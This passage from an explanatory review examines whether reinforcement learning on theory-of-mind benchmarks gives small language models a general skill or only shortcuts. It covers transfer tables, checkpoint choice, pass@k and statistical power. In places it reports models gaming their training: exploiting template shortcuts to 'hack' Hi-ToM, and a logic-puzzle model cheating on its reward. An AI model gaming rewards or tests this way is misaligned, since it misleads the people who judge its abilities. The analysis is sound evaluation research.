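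Hu and colleagues nevertheless argue that their method, REINFORCE++, overfits less than GRPO. They trained models with both methods on only 30 problems from the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination and tested them on the 2025 exam. The GRPO model scored 95% on the training problems and 0% on the new ones, while the REINFORCE++ model scored 71% and 2.5%. On logic puzzles harder than those in training, REINFORCE++ averaged 62.1% and GRPO 55.7%. However, Hu and colleagues were testing their own method, and 2.5% is still very poor. They also expect batches of about 1,024 answers or more, while a batch in Sarangi and Salam's study probably held 64 (eight questions with eight answers each), so the benefit may have been smaller there.

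This makes it unlikely that Sarangi and Salam found no transfer simply because they chose an algorithm that overfits more. If Hu and colleagues are right, GRPO would have done no better. Nobody has settled this for belief stories, because the two studies also differ in their data, sampling and tests.

### Accuracy over ten epochs

Sarangi and Salam plotted average accuracy after each epoch, separately for the datasets in the training mix and for the rest. Accuracy on the datasets in the mix rose throughout. By the end of training, the gains over the untrained model averaged about 65 percentage points on FANToM, 35 on Hi-ToM and 22 on ExploreToM. The test questions were new, so memorised answers don't explain these gains.

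The gain on FANToM looks larger than it is because the untrained model started below chance. It scored 27% with step-by-step reasoning, while random guessing on a two-way question gives 50%. If all the questions were two-way, the model was systematically choosing the wrong option. Guessing at random would then have raised its score by 23 points, and choosing the opposite option each time would have raised it much more.

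Accuracy on the other datasets doesn't rise with longer training, and Sarangi and Salam describe it in two ways. The caption of their plot describes it as "stagnating or falling", while they write in the text that it stayed stagnant with no significant changes. If accuracy stays flat, the model has learned something that is useless outside the training sources but has lost nothing. A fall would mean that training has damaged something that worked before, or has strengthened a habit that gives wrong answers elsewhere.

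The plotted averages are better evidence for stagnation than for a general decline, though an average can stay flat while one dataset's score rises and another's falls. Accuracy did fall on some datasets, with the worst drop on FANToM, from 27% to 14.5% after training on ExploreToM alone. Since 27% was already below chance, the cause may be a stronger bias towards the wrong option more than a lost skill.

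A flat line doesn't rule out small gains either. Sarangi and Salam's OpenToM test has 600 questions, so at about 60% accuracy the margin of error on a single score is roughly ±4 points. A gain of 2 points would be hard to see, though one as large as the gains on the training sources would be obvious.

They call the pattern a classic signature of overfitting, but it differs from ordinary overfitting. There, a model improves on its training questions and gets worse on new questions from the same source, as Hu and colleagues' GRPO model did on the two AIME exams. Sarangi and Salam's models kept improving on new questions from the same source, so they had learned something general about Hi-ToM or FANToM. It may have been a shortcut or a real but narrow skill, but it didn't help with other tests.

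Lu and colleagues plot the score during training, which was still rising after 800 steps, and the length of the responses, which shrank in the smaller models. We can't tell from these curves when the models' gains on other tests appeared, or whether more training would have increased or reversed them.

Sarangi and Salam revised their claim in the version that appeared in the *Findings of the Association for Computational Linguistics* in July 2026. In the abstract, they acknowledge some improvements on out-of-distribution tests, but say that these "occur unpredictably across the training run" and don't carry over to other out-of-distribution benchmarks. A researcher could therefore report transfer on one benchmark if they stopped training at the right moment, but might find none if they stopped a little earlier or later.

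### Choosing which checkpoint to report

Sarangi and Salam trained for ten epochs, saving copies of the model (checkpoints) along the way, and then evaluated the checkpoint that did best on validation questions from the same datasets as the training questions. This is normal practice, and it avoids using the held-out tests to choose the checkpoint. But if the model learns a shortcut that works on the training questions, the shortcut will also work on the validation questions, and the best checkpoint may be the one that applies it most consistently. Evaluating only that checkpoint would miss a more general ability that appeared in the third epoch and faded by the eighth.

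Choosing the checkpoint by its score on the held-out test is worse, because it turns chance variation into an apparent gain. If a model's true accuracy on a 600-question test is 59% at each of ten checkpoints, each measured score has a standard error of about 2 points, and the highest of ten independent scores will on average be about 1.5 standard errors above the true value. The best checkpoint would then score about 62%, an apparent gain of 3 points. On a subtest with only 100 questions, the apparent gain would be 7 or 8 points. In practice the inflation is somewhat smaller, because successive checkpoints answer the same questions and tend to make the same mistakes.

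The remedy is to choose the checkpoint using one unfamiliar dataset and measure the result on another. If the chosen checkpoint also does better on the second dataset, the gain is unlikely to be due to chance. Sarangi and Salam report in the abstract of their revised paper that gains don't carry over in this way. Researchers can also fix the number of steps in advance, publish the whole curve, and repeat the run with different random seeds to see whether a gain reappears at the same point.

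### Narrow training in logic and mathematics

*Logic-RL* (Xie, Gao and Ren, 2025), whose success encouraged both theory of mind teams, trained its model on about 5,000 puzzles of a single kind, "knights and knaves", in which knights always tell the truth and knaves always lie. In one example, Zoey says that Oliver is not a knight, and Oliver says that he is a knight if and only if Zoey is a knave. If Zoey were a knight, Oliver would be a knave, but then his statement would be true, which is impossible for a knave. So Zoey is a knave and Oliver is a knight.

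The resulting gains in mathematics were on AIME and another competition, and the model also began to check and reflect on its own work. *Logic-RL* used only a format reward and an answer reward, which its authors refined as they watched for ways the model was cheating. Both theory of mind studies based their reward design on work of this kind. Simple rewards and artificial training data can therefore be enough for transfer, at least in mathematics. *RuleReasoner* also reported a favourable result for small models. Its 4B model reached 78.3% on out-of-distribution reasoning tasks after reinforcement learning on rule-based problems.

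This result may not carry over to belief stories, for two reasons. First, the puzzles require the model to try out assumptions and look for contradictions, which is also useful in mathematics. A belief story whose answer is always the last container doesn't require this. Second, the model needs relevant knowledge to begin with. Qwen2.5 models had seen a great deal of mathematics before this training, so better checking could help them use what they already knew. Lu and colleagues tested their own models on 1,319 school-level mathematics problems and found that reinforcement learning on belief stories had neither improved nor harmed their performance.

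The general question is still open. In *Generalization of RLVR Using Causal Reasoning as a Testbed* (2025), Lu, Zhao and colleagues describe the conditions for robust generalization as underexplored, and they kept that description in their March 2026 revision. They are a different team from the one that trained on belief stories.

### Pass@k and the dispute over new ability

Even a real gain on an unfamiliar test leaves open what the training did. It may have given the model a new ability, or it may have made the model use an old one more reliably. Researchers try to separate these with a measure called pass@k. They let the model answer each question k times and count the question as solved if at least one answer is correct. If the chance of success on each attempt is p, then for one question:

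pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy. With a large k, the measure shows which questions the model can solve at all, even if it rarely does. An invented example with two questions shows how the two can diverge:

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of success per attempt, question 1 | 5% | 60% |
| Chance of success per attempt, question 2 | 2% | 0% |
| Average pass@1 | 3.5% | 30% |
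| Average pass@64 | 84% | 50% |

The trained model is far more accurate on a single attempt. But the untrained model can solve both questions if it gets enough attempts, and the trained model can solve only one.

Yue and colleagues argued in 2025 that RLVR often has this effect. In their experiments, trained models did better with few attempts, but the original models caught up or overtook them when both had many. They concluded that the training mostly made models better at finding solutions they could already reach. In response, ProRL, a project on prolonged reinforcement learning, argued that longer training on a varied set of tasks can produce solutions that the original model doesn't find no matter how many attempts it gets. This supports long training on broad data, but gives little support to ten passes over 900 belief questions.

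According to *Some Interesting Papers on RLVR*, a forum post that collects research findings, RLVR leaves about 80% of a model's parameters unchanged, compared with about 20% for SFT. This fits the first view but doesn't prove it, because a small change to the parameters could still have a large effect on behaviour. On theory of mind itself, de Haan and colleagues lean towards the first view, since they attribute the robustness of reasoning models to greater reliability.

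Pass@k scores also need careful reading, because a model gets full credit for a question it solves only once in k attempts. On the 2025 AIME exam, Hu and colleagues' REINFORCE++ model scored 2.5% with one attempt and 40% with sixteen. The exam has 30 questions, so sixteen attempts at each make 480 answers. Twelve correct answers, each to a different question, would produce both scores.

Guessing is also a problem on theory of mind tests. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a lucky guess is rare. But on ToMi, where the answer is one of two containers, random guessing gives a pass@8 of 99.6%. On Hi-ToM, which has about seven containers per story, picking one at random gives a pass@16 of about 92%. An untrained model would therefore seem to have the ability already, and any comparison at large k would be meaningless.

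Pass@k would be stricter with the all-or-nothing scoring that Le and colleagues use for ToMi. Hi-ToM asks five questions per story, and guessing at random among seven containers would get all five right about once in 17,000 attempts. If an untrained model never got all five right in hundreds of attempts and a trained model often did, the training would have added more than reliability. The added ability could still be a shortcut, so the stories would also have to come from a source the model had not trained on.

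## Choosing tests the model has not trained on

A test drawn from the same source as the training data can't show whether a model has learned an ability or a shortcut, so the questions have to come from a different source. How different that source should be depends on what we want to learn. Each step away from the training data removes some of its patterns but leaves others.

### Five distances from the training data

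The useful test closest to the training data uses new stories from the same script, with new names and objects. A trained model that does well on them hasn't merely memorised its training stories, but it could still be relying on any shortcut the script allows.

A reworded test keeps the plots of the training stories but changes the sentences. A model that passes doesn't depend on the exact phrasing of a template, but it could still be using a shortcut based on the plot, such as naming the only room in the story.

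A sibling benchmark comes from a different script with a similar design. A gain on it means that what the model learned still works when story length, the number of characters and the mix of questions change, but this may also be true of rules that exploit the shared design.

Asking a new type of question about the same kind of stories tests whether the model has learned to work out who knows what or only to match one type of question with one type of answer. If it has learned to work out who knows what, it should be able to use that information whether the question asks for a yes or no or for a list of names. Learning only the matching would not help it with the new format.

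An unrelated benchmark has different authors, questions and ways of making stories. Few shortcuts would work on both it and the training data, so a gain on it is the best evidence of a general ability. A failure is harder to interpret, because the benchmark may also need skills that the training didn't cover. On a test that closely resembles the training data, a failure is much stronger evidence against a general ability than a success is for one.

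The table gives one result for a 7B model at each distance. The second and third rows come from Lu and colleagues, and the others from Sarangi and Salam.

| Distance | Trained on | Tested on | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New stories, same source | ExploreToM | ExploreToM | 57.5% | 85.1% |
| Reworded stories | Hi-ToM and ExploreToM | ExploreToM rewritten as prose | 45.4% | 74.8% |
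| Sibling benchmark | Hi-ToM and ExploreToM | ToMi | 54.7% | 74.0% |
| New question format | FANToM | FANToM list questions | 43.0% | 40.9% |
| Unrelated benchmark | FANToM | OpenToM | 59.2% | 59.9% |

The gains are large in the first three rows and absent in the last two. The rows come from different training runs, not a single controlled experiment, but they show that the two teams' results are compatible. Lu and colleagues didn't test on OpenToM, and Sarangi and Salam didn't test on ToMi.

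### Near tests: prose versions and ToMi

Lu and colleagues trained five models only on ExploreToM stories written as bare lists of actions. They then tested the models on 1,066 questions about stories in that form, and on a version in which a language model had rewritten the stories as prose. The 7B model's accuracy rose from 59.4% to 91.7% on the bare stories and from 45.4% to 74.8% on the prose. All five models gained between 18 and 36 points on the prose, so what they learned doesn't depend entirely on the wording of the bare stories.

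But the prose versions have the same plots and the same shortcuts. In the flashlight story, the tent is still the obvious answer to the question of which room Kayla will search. In the typewriter story, the plastic storage bin is still the last container mentioned.

The lower score on prose may also be due to the rewriting, which can change the facts. In the bare flashlight story, Amelia secretly sees only the second of Abigail's two moves. In the prose version, she watches Abigail's "quiet adjustments", which suggests that she saw both. The correct answer to a question about what Amelia saw could then differ between the versions, but the answer key stays the same.

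The test stories may also not have been new to the model. ExploreToM has 13,309 questions on 619 stories, or about 21 per story, so a model can be tested on a new question about a story it has already trained on. Lu and colleagues don't say whether they kept the test stories out of training. In a repeat of the experiment, splitting the data by story instead of by question would prevent this overlap.

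ToMi was not in the training data, but it is closely related to Hi-ToM. He and colleagues built Hi-ToM by adapting a script for first- and second-order stories that Nematzadeh and colleagues had published in 2018. They followed ToMi in asking progressively harder questions about each story and in adding distracting sentences about what characters like. The wording of the stories is also nearly the same. A typical Hi-ToM story has "Olivia moved the tangerine to the blue_pantry", and a typical ToMi story has "Amelia moved the jeans to the treasure_chest".

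| Average per story | ToMi | Hi-ToM |
|---|---|---|
| Lines | 8.9 | 26.5 |
| Characters | 2.8 | 5 |
| Containers | 2 | 7.4 |

For a model trained on Hi-ToM, a ToMi story is roughly a short Hi-ToM story without deception. The 7B model gained 19 points on ToMi, and random variation could explain only a point or two of that, because the test has 5,994 questions. The other four models gained between 22 and 32 points. The smallest of them, with 0.5 billion parameters, rose from 29% to 54%, which is about the 50% expected from guessing.

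A result from Oh and colleagues also suggests that ToMi is close to the training data. They used GRPO with a free reasoning trace to train a 7B model on a set that included ToMi questions, and it scored 71.5% on held-out ToMi questions. Lu and colleagues' 7B model, trained on Hi-ToM and ExploreToM but no ToMi questions, scored 74.0%. The two teams used different samples and prompts, so the difference in scores means little, but training on Hi-ToM and ExploreToM seems to have helped on ToMi about as much as training on ToMi would have.

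Whether a shortcut could produce this gain depends on the shortcut. In one ToMi story that Lu and colleagues print, Emily and Ava are in a room with a pumpkin in a basket. Ava leaves, and Emily moves the pumpkin to a bottle. The question is where Emily thinks Ava will search. The correct answer is the basket, but Lu and colleagues' 7B model for long inputs, which scored 81% on ToMi overall, answered "the bottle". The rule about the outermost agent's exit gives no answer because Emily never leaves, and using the place where she last saw the pumpkin gives the bottle. A more exact rule, to name the object's place when the first of the two people left their shared scene, gives the basket. A model that had learned this exact rule from Hi-ToM would do well on ToMi without being able to handle a story of another kind.

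### Far tests: Sarangi and Salam's results

Sarangi and Salam trained seven versions of the same 7B model and tested each on all the datasets. Bold figures are for datasets that the model was trained on.

| Training mix | ExploreToM | FANToM | Hi-ToM | OpenToM | FANToM lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, direct answer | 60.5 | 20.5 | 40.6 | 55.3 | 29.6 |
| None, step by step | 57.5 | 27.0 | 44.4 | 59.2 | 43.0 |
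| Hi-ToM | 56.9 | 18.5 | **82.9** | 59.9 | 45.8 |
| FANToM | 54.4 | **91.5** | 41.7 | 59.9 | 40.9 |
| ExploreToM | **85.1** | 14.5 | 37.1 | 60.0 | 43.2 |
| Hi-ToM, FANToM | 59.5 | **93.0** | **71.7** | 61.8 | 44.0 |
| Hi-ToM, ExploreToM | **83.2** | 24.0 | **81.2** | 61.2 | 45.9 |
| FANToM, ExploreToM | **79.0** | **91.0** | 42.5 | 56.9 | 43.6 |
| All three | **81.1** | **92.0** | **81.2** | 59.4 | 41.8 |

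The bold figures are all far above the untrained scores, but almost none of the others are. Scores on OpenToM stay between 56.9% and 61.8% across all seven training mixes, compared with 59.2% for the untrained model with step-by-step prompting. Training on a wider mix doesn't help either, since the model trained on all three datasets scores 59.4%.

A 7B model can improve on OpenToM despite any noise in the test and the difficulty of its questions. Questions about fullness and accessibility, for example, need two steps. The model has to work out where a character thinks an object is, and then what follows from that, such as whether a container has become fuller. Zhong and colleagues trained a 7B model directly on OpenToM, using RL with reasoning, and its score rose from 46% to 89%. Sarangi and Salam used a different selection of questions and OpenToM's longer stories, but there was clearly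 room to improve.

Hi-ToM and OpenToM both ask second-order questions about places, so these questions allow the most direct comparison. After training on Hi-ToM, the model's accuracy on them rose from 48% to 78% in Hi-ToM but went from 44% to 42% in OpenToM. The OpenToM location questions need no extra step about fullness, so a general skill at working out what one person thinks another believes should have helped. The lack of improvement on them is stronger evidence against such a skill than the flat OpenToM average.

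The FANToM list questions use the same kind of conversations as the training questions but ask for everyone who knows a fact, or everyone who could answer a question. The model trained on FANToM alone got 91.5% of the two-way belief questions right and 40.9% of the list questions. Training raised its score on the two-way questions by 64 points without raising its score on the list questions, which counts against the model. The low list score alone would not, because there are more ways to get a list wrong than a choice between two options. The forum post *frontier models still lag behind humans at robust belief* reports a gap between the two formats even in current frontier models, whereas people score almost the same on both.

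Training on ExploreToM also lowered accuracy on two tests. On FANToM, accuracy fell from 27.0% to 14.5%, a drop of nearly four standard errors with 300 test questions, so it isn't noise. On Hi-ToM, it fell from 44.4% to 37.1%. That drop is only about two standard errors, but Zhong and colleagues, using a different algorithm, also found that RL on ExploreToM made a 7B model worse at Hi-ToM, by 8 points.

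### What the averages hide

Training on FANToM raised accuracy on OpenToM's first-order location questions from 79% to 90%. With about 100 such questions, the gain is a little over two standard errors and would be significant on its own. But the table has 28 such comparisons (seven mixes and four groups of OpenToM questions), so at the usual 5% threshold we should expect one or two to look significant by chance.

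The other mixes with FANToM in them give a better check. If FANToM taught the model something about location, they should show it as well:

| Training mix | OpenToM, first-order location |
|---|---|
| None, step by step | 79% |
| FANToM | 90% |
| Hi-ToM, FANToM | 83% |
| FANToM, ExploreToM | 74% |
| All three | 75% |

Two of the four are below the untrained score, and the average over all seven mixes is 79.4%. The 90% is probably luck, or else an effect that disappears when other belief stories are added.

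Accuracy changed more consistently on two other groups of questions. It rose on fullness questions after all seven kinds of training, from 56.3% to an average of 60.3%, and fell on accessibility questions after all seven, from 61.6% to an average of 58.4%. This consistency is weaker evidence than it seems, because all seven comparisons in each group use the same score from the untrained model. If that score happened to be 4 points too low, every trained model would appear to have improved, and an error of that size is common with about 200 questions per group.

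The list questions show a clearer pattern. Sarangi and Salam report results for two kinds, "answerability" (who could answer this question?) and "information access" (who knows this fact?).

| | Answerability | Information access |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained, step by step | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| Average of the four models trained with FANToM | 40.3% | 44.9% |
| Average of the three models trained without it | 52.3% | 37.7% |

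All four models trained with FANToM did worse on answerability than all three trained without it. So FANToM training probably changed how the model answers list questions, and the overall figure near 43% doesn't show this because the two changes cancel out. This is still not transfer of theory of mind. Both kinds of question depend on who took part in the relevant stretch of conversation, so getting better at tracking that should have raised both scores. A change in answering habits, such as how readily the model adds a name to the list, could raise one score and lower the other.

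### Which untrained score to subtract

The amount of transfer measured depends on the baseline. Sarangi and Salam give two scores for the untrained model, one for direct answers and one with step-by-step prompting. On the list questions, the model trained on Hi-ToM scores 45.8%, which is 16.2 points above the untrained model's direct answers (29.6%) but only 2.8 points above its step-by-step answers (43.0%). The gain looks like strong transfer to an unfamiliar format when measured against direct answers, but like very little when measured against step-by-step ones.

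The untrained model's step-by-step score is the fair baseline, because the trained model also writes a reasoning trace before it answers. If we compare against direct answers instead, we credit the training with 13 points that could be gained just by changing the prompt. The choice of baseline also matters on OpenToM, where the best trained model is 6.5 points above the direct answers but only 2.6 above the step-by-step ones. Sarangi and Salam use the step-by-step score when they conclude that no model improved significantly.

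Prompt changes other than asking for reasoning also affect accuracy. Oh and colleagues raised untrained models' accuracy by an average of 6.9 points by asking them to write an if-then rule about the story before answering. On OpenToM questions about location, their 7B model went from 46.5% to 62.4%, a bigger change than any on OpenToM in Sarangi and Salam's table.

Lu and colleagues used step-by-step prompting for their untrained models, but the conditions weren't identical to those for the trained models. The untrained models had to reply in JSON, a structured data format, while the trained models replied with the markers from their training. The trained models' prompt also stated two assumptions about the stories, one being that characters see everything that happens before they leave a room. Lu and colleagues left these out for the untrained models because they found that the assumptions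 didn't improve those models' performance and sometimes made it worse.

That is reasonable, since it gives the untrained models their better prompt. But the 0.5B model's 29% on ToMi, where guessing gives 50%, suggests that it often failed to give a usable answer. Part of such a model's gain from training may come from learning to name one container clearly. A useful control would be to train a copy with only the format reward and subtract its score instead of the untrained model's. Any remaining gain would come from the answer reward.

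### How small a gain the test could show

Sarangi and Salam found no significant gain on OpenToM, but a small test can miss a real one. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, sets out the formulas for working out how large a gain a test could miss. He treats the questions in a test as a random sample from all the questions that its makers could have written. The standard error of an accuracy p on n questions is then:

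SE = √(p × (1 − p) / n)

Sarangi and Salam sampled 100 questions from each of six OpenToM tasks, or about 600 in total. At 60% accuracy:

SE = √(0.6 × 0.4 / 600) = 0.02, or 2 points

To compare two models by their separate scores, we combine the two standard errors:

SE of the difference = √(2² + 2²) ≈ 2.8 points

A difference has to exceed 1.96 standard errors to be significant at the 5% level, so two scores near 60% must be about 5.5 points apart. The best of the seven models scored 2.6 points above the untrained one, and the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from a loss of 3 points to a gain of 8.

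A true gain of exactly 5.5 points would reach significance only about half the time, since the measured gain is as likely to fall below the true value as above it. The true gain had to be about 8 points for the study to have an 80% chance of detecting it. The study could therefore easily have missed a transfer gain of 3 to 5 points from any single mix, which is the size of one of the two gains that Zhong and colleagues report from training on OpenToM. It is very unlikely to have missed a gain comparable to the 22 to 65 points on the training sources.

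Together, the seven trained models average 59.9% on OpenToM, 0.7 points above the untrained model. Even if we treat all eight scores as independent, the margin of error on that average gain is about 4 points. So it is unlikely that every mix raised the score by 5 points or more, though a single mix could have.

These margins are best cases because the formula assumes that the questions are independent. Benchmarks often ask several questions about one story, and a model that misreads the story may get them all wrong. Miller corrects for this by treating each story as a cluster. On one reading-comprehension test, the corrected standard error was three times the uncorrected one, and on another it was only 10% larger. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that the standard errors in typical evaluations are 40% to 60% too small.

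### Pairing the questions and repeating the training

The trained and untrained models answered the same OpenToM questions, and the calculation above makes no use of that. Some questions are hard for both models and some are easy for both, and this shared difficulty adds noise to each score but not to the difference between them. Miller recommends computing the difference question by question, which gives:

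SE of the paired difference = √(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2 × SE_A × SE_B × correlation)

The correlation measures how much the two models tend to succeed on the same questions. A correlation of 0.5 reduces the standard error from 2.8 points to 2.0.

Suppose only the trained model is right on 68 of the 600 questions, and only the untrained model is right on another 52. The net gain is 16 questions, or 2.7 points, almost exactly what the best model gained. If training had no effect, each model would be equally likely to be the one that is right on any of these 120 questions, and the net gain would have a standard error of √120 ≈ 11 questions. A net gain of 16 is therefore within the range of chance, and it would have to reach 22 questions, or 3.7 points, to be significant.

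More questions would also help. OpenToM has plenty, and Oh and colleagues used 2,384 questions of a single type about location. The table assumes scores near 60% and a correlation of 0.5.

| Design | Gap needed for significance | True gain with an 80% chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| 600 questions, separate scores | 5.5 points | 7.9 points |
| 600 questions, paired | 3.9 points | 5.6 points |
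| 2,400 questions, separate scores | 2.8 points | 4.0 points |
| 2,400 questions, paired | 2.0 points | 2.8 points |

Pairing requires only the record of which questions each model got right. Publishing those records would let other researchers do the calculation.

A third source of noise is the model's own sampling. According to *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing evaluation results, two runs of the same model can differ by more than the published gap between two models. Asking each question several times and averaging the results reduces this noise. In an example from Miller, with questions spread evenly from very easy to very hard, four answers per question halve the variance, which lowers the standard error by about 30%. Going beyond a handful of answers reduces it little further.

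These measures make the comparison between two particular models more precise, but only repeated training runs can show whether the result would hold, because a different random seed would produce a different model. Sarangi and Salam trained one model per mix. Their seven OpenToM scores have a standard deviation of only 1.6 points despite the different training data, so repeated runs would probably agree fairly well on the overall average. Scores on individual groups of questions varied much more, and a few repeats of the FANToM run would have shown whether the 90% on first-order location was a fluke.

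Zhong and colleagues average their main results over three seeds. Oh and colleagues do the same and add a paired test. Oh and colleagues report that models trained to write rules beat those trained with free reasoning by 7.2 points (95% confidence interval 6.2 to 8.4). This estimate is much more precise than any in the two 2025 studies, but the test questions came from the same four benchmarks as the training questions. The interval is for the average difference across those benchmarks. For individual Qwen models, the difference ranged from -7.4 points on OpenToM to +16.7 on Hi-ToM, so the difference on a fifth benchmark could easily fall outside the interval.

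## Testing on more deeply nested beliefs

Another way to hold material out of training is to test the model on a higher order of belief than any it trained on. Someone who can work out what Anne thinks Sally thinks can also work out what Bill thinks Anne thinks Sally thinks, because each extra level repeats the same step. A model that had learned this step should manage at least one level more than it trained on, but with some loss of accuracy, since each step is another chance for error. If a model handled each level correctly 90% of the time, it would score 90% at first order, 81% at second, 73% at third and 66% at fourth.

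Untrained models get worse with depth. As the order rose from zero to four, joint accuracy on Hi-ToM fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero (He et al.), and *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) also describes a systematic decline. Longer sentences may explain part of such a decline. *LLMs achieve adult human performance on higher-order theory of mind tasks* (2024), which tests up to sixth order, therefore compares belief questions with factual ones of equal grammatical complexity, a control that Hi-ToM lacks.

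### Fourth-order scores after training up to third order

Lu and colleagues trained models on questions of orders zero to three. They tested them on 600 fourth-order questions from the same script and on the original Hi-ToM, which covers all five orders.

| Model | Fourth order, untrained | Fourth order, after RL | Original Hi-ToM, after RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 23.8% | 85.8% | 70.8% |
| 1.5B | 25.2% | 89.3% | 79.2% |
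| 3B | 27.5% | 88.2% | 81.2% |
| 7B | 28.8% | 82.8% | 83.3% |
| 7B, long inputs | 17.8% | 94.5% | 84.5% |

GPT-4o scored 46.2% on the same fourth-order questions and DeepSeek-v3 scored 58.7%, so even the 0.5B model beat both of these far larger models. Lu and colleagues say the trained models successfully generalized to a level that is extremely hard for untrained models and for people. With 600 questions, the gains are far too large to be due to chance.

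The last column is a reason to doubt that the 0.5B model can really follow four nested beliefs. Fourth-order questions make up a fifth of the original Hi-ToM. If the model did as well on those as on the separate 600 questions, it averaged only about 67% on the other four orders, which include plain questions of fact. It also did little better than guessing on ToMi, whose questions go no higher than second order. A model that could follow four nested beliefs should do much better on ToMi.

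### Training on one order at a time

To look at depth more closely, Sarangi and Salam trained six more 7B models in addition to the one they had trained on Hi-ToM's first three orders. Each of the six trained on a different selection of orders, with 900 questions divided equally among those orders. Bold figures are for orders the model trained on.

| Trained on | First order | Second order | Third order | Fourth order |
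|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 65.8% | 48.3% | 29.2% | 34.2% |
| Order 1 | **75.0%** | 56.7% | 38.3% | 27.5% |
| Order 2 | 41.7% | **67.5%** | 76.7% | 70.8% |
| Order 3 | 43.3% | 59.2% | **70.0%** | 72.5% |
| Order 4 | 35.0% | 52.5% | 73.3% | **85.8%** |
| Orders 1 and 2 | **75.8%** | **75.8%** | 68.9% | 62.5% |
| Orders 1 to 3 | **73.3%** | **77.5%** | **86.7%** | 94.2% |
| Orders 1 to 4 | **63.3%** | **71.7%** | **85.8%** | **94.2%** |

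Each order probably has 120 test questions, because all but one of these percentages correspond to a whole number of correct answers out of 120 (the exception, 68.9%, fits 82 out of 119). With 120 questions, the difference between two scores must be about 13 points near 50%, 12 points near 70%, and 8 points near 90% to be significant at the 5% level.

The model trained on orders one to three scored 21 points higher on the unseen fourth order than on the first, a difference of more than four standard errors. The increases between neighbouring orders were only 4, 9 and 8 points, so the evidence is stronger for an overall rise than for a rise at every step. The three models trained on Hi-ToM together with other datasets also did better at fourth order than at first. Models trained only on FANToM, ExploreToM or both still got worse with depth, so the reversal comes from training on Hi-ToM.

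First-order accuracy fell just as clearly. Training on fourth-order questions alone cut it from 65.8% to 35.0%, a drop of about five standard errors, and training on second- or third-order questions alone cut it by more than 20 points. A model that had learned to nest beliefs would be unlikely to get worse at first-order questions, since working out what Anne thinks Sally thinks includes working out what somebody thinks.

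Other differences are too small to interpret. Sarangi and Salam report that training on first-order questions alone lowered fourth-order accuracy from 34.2% to 27.5%, but that drop is only about one standard error. None of this model's four scores differs significantly from the untrained model's, so there is no reliable sign of transfer to higher orders or of harm.

The model trained on first- and second-order questions behaves much as the recursive account predicts. It scores 40 points higher than the untrained model on third-order questions and 28 points higher on fourth-order questions, and its accuracy falls with depth. Adding third-order questions to the training mix makes accuracy rise with depth instead.

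Each row comes from a single training run, and results can differ widely between runs. When Lu and colleagues used SFT on 800, 1,600 and 3,200 questions, their 7B model for long inputs scored 86%, 65% and 94% at fourth order. The amount of data doesn't explain the dip at 1,600. A 20-point gap between two rows of the table could therefore also come from variation between runs, but the reversal has appeared in several runs.

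### What an inverted difficulty curve shows

Sarangi and Salam consider the inverted curve their most compelling evidence that the model was "hacking" the dataset. They argue that higher orders should be harder for a model with a genuine theory of mind, so a model that does better on them must be using some pattern in the templates that becomes more predictive with depth.

Zhong and colleagues support this conclusion. A similar inversion prompted their audit, with scores above 95% at third and fourth order but 89.5% at first and second. Their exit rule is right 99% of the time at third and fourth order.

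The weak point is the premise that higher orders must be harder. It holds for a reasoner who builds up the beliefs one inside another, but a correct procedure for Hi-ToM doesn't have to work that way. One such procedure is the more exact rule that fitted both stories from the audit, which goes by the first exit among the people named in the question. He and colleagues print a story in which five people enter a workshop where there is a pear in a red treasure chest. Each in turn either moves the pear or leaves it alone, and then goes out:

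| Order of leaving | Where the pear is at that moment |
|---|---|
| 1. Emma | Blue suitcase |
| 2. Charlotte | Blue suitcase |
| 3. Benjamin | Blue suitcase |
| 4. Aiden | Blue crate |
| 5. Isabella | Red treasure chest |

The original story ends with two claims made outside the room, which we can leave out for now. Aiden thinks the pear is in the crate, where it was when he left. But whether the question is where Aiden thinks Emma thinks it is or where Emma thinks Aiden thinks it is, the answer is the suitcase, because Emma left first. For one round without conversations, the rule is:

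answer = L(min(t₁, t₂, …, t_k))

L(t) is the object's location at time t, k is the order of the question, and t₁ to t_k are the times when the people named in the question left.

The number of names, k, affects which exit is likely to matter. The script picks the names at random, so if they are all different, the chance that the answer depends on the j-th exit is C(5 − j, k − 1) / C(5, k), where C(n, m) is the number of ways to choose m people from n.

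| Exit that settles the answer | First order | Second order | Third order | Fourth order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% |
| Second | 20% | 30% | 30% | 20% |
| Third | 20% | 20% | 10% | 0% |
| Fourth | 20% | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| Fifth | 20% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Average number of turns to follow | 3 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.2 |

A fourth-order question names four of the five people, so it must include at least one of the first two to leave. The question is long, but its answer is settled near the start of the round. A first-order question may be about the last person to leave, and then the model has to follow the object through every move.

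This makes higher orders easier for two very different methods. One is a crude shortcut that ignores the names in the question and always gives the object's location at the first exit. Each character moves the object about half the time, so this shortcut is often right even when a later exit settles the answer. The other is the correct procedure, carried out with occasional slips. Suppose a model follows each character's turn correctly 90% of the time and any slip makes the answer wrong. For one-round stories without conversations, the two methods would score as follows, next to two of the trained models:

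| | First order | Second order | Third order | Fourth order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always use the first exit | 39% | 61% | 78% | 90% |
| Model trained on order 4 | 35.0% | 52.5% | 73.3% | 85.8% |
| Correct procedure with slips | 74% | 81% | 86% | 88% |
| Model trained on orders 1 to 3 | 73.3% | 77.5% | 86.7% | 94.2% |

The first row assumes that nobody moves the object back to an earlier container. Such moves would raise the first-order figure most. The third row is calculated from a 90% figure chosen to match the first-order score, so only the shape of that row is informative. The real test also has longer stories and deceptive claims. Even so, both methods produce an inverted curve, so we can't tell from the inversion alone whether a model is using a shortcut.

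The level of the first-order score is more informative. The model trained only on fourth-order questions scores very much like the crude shortcut, which earns about 90% of the reward on fourth-order questions but fails on most first-order ones. The model trained on orders one to three can't be using only that shortcut, because it scores 73% at first order. It may have learned the correct procedure, or it may use the shortcut for long questions and answer short ones as it did before training. The second is a serious possibility because its first-order score is not significantly above the untrained model's 65.8%.

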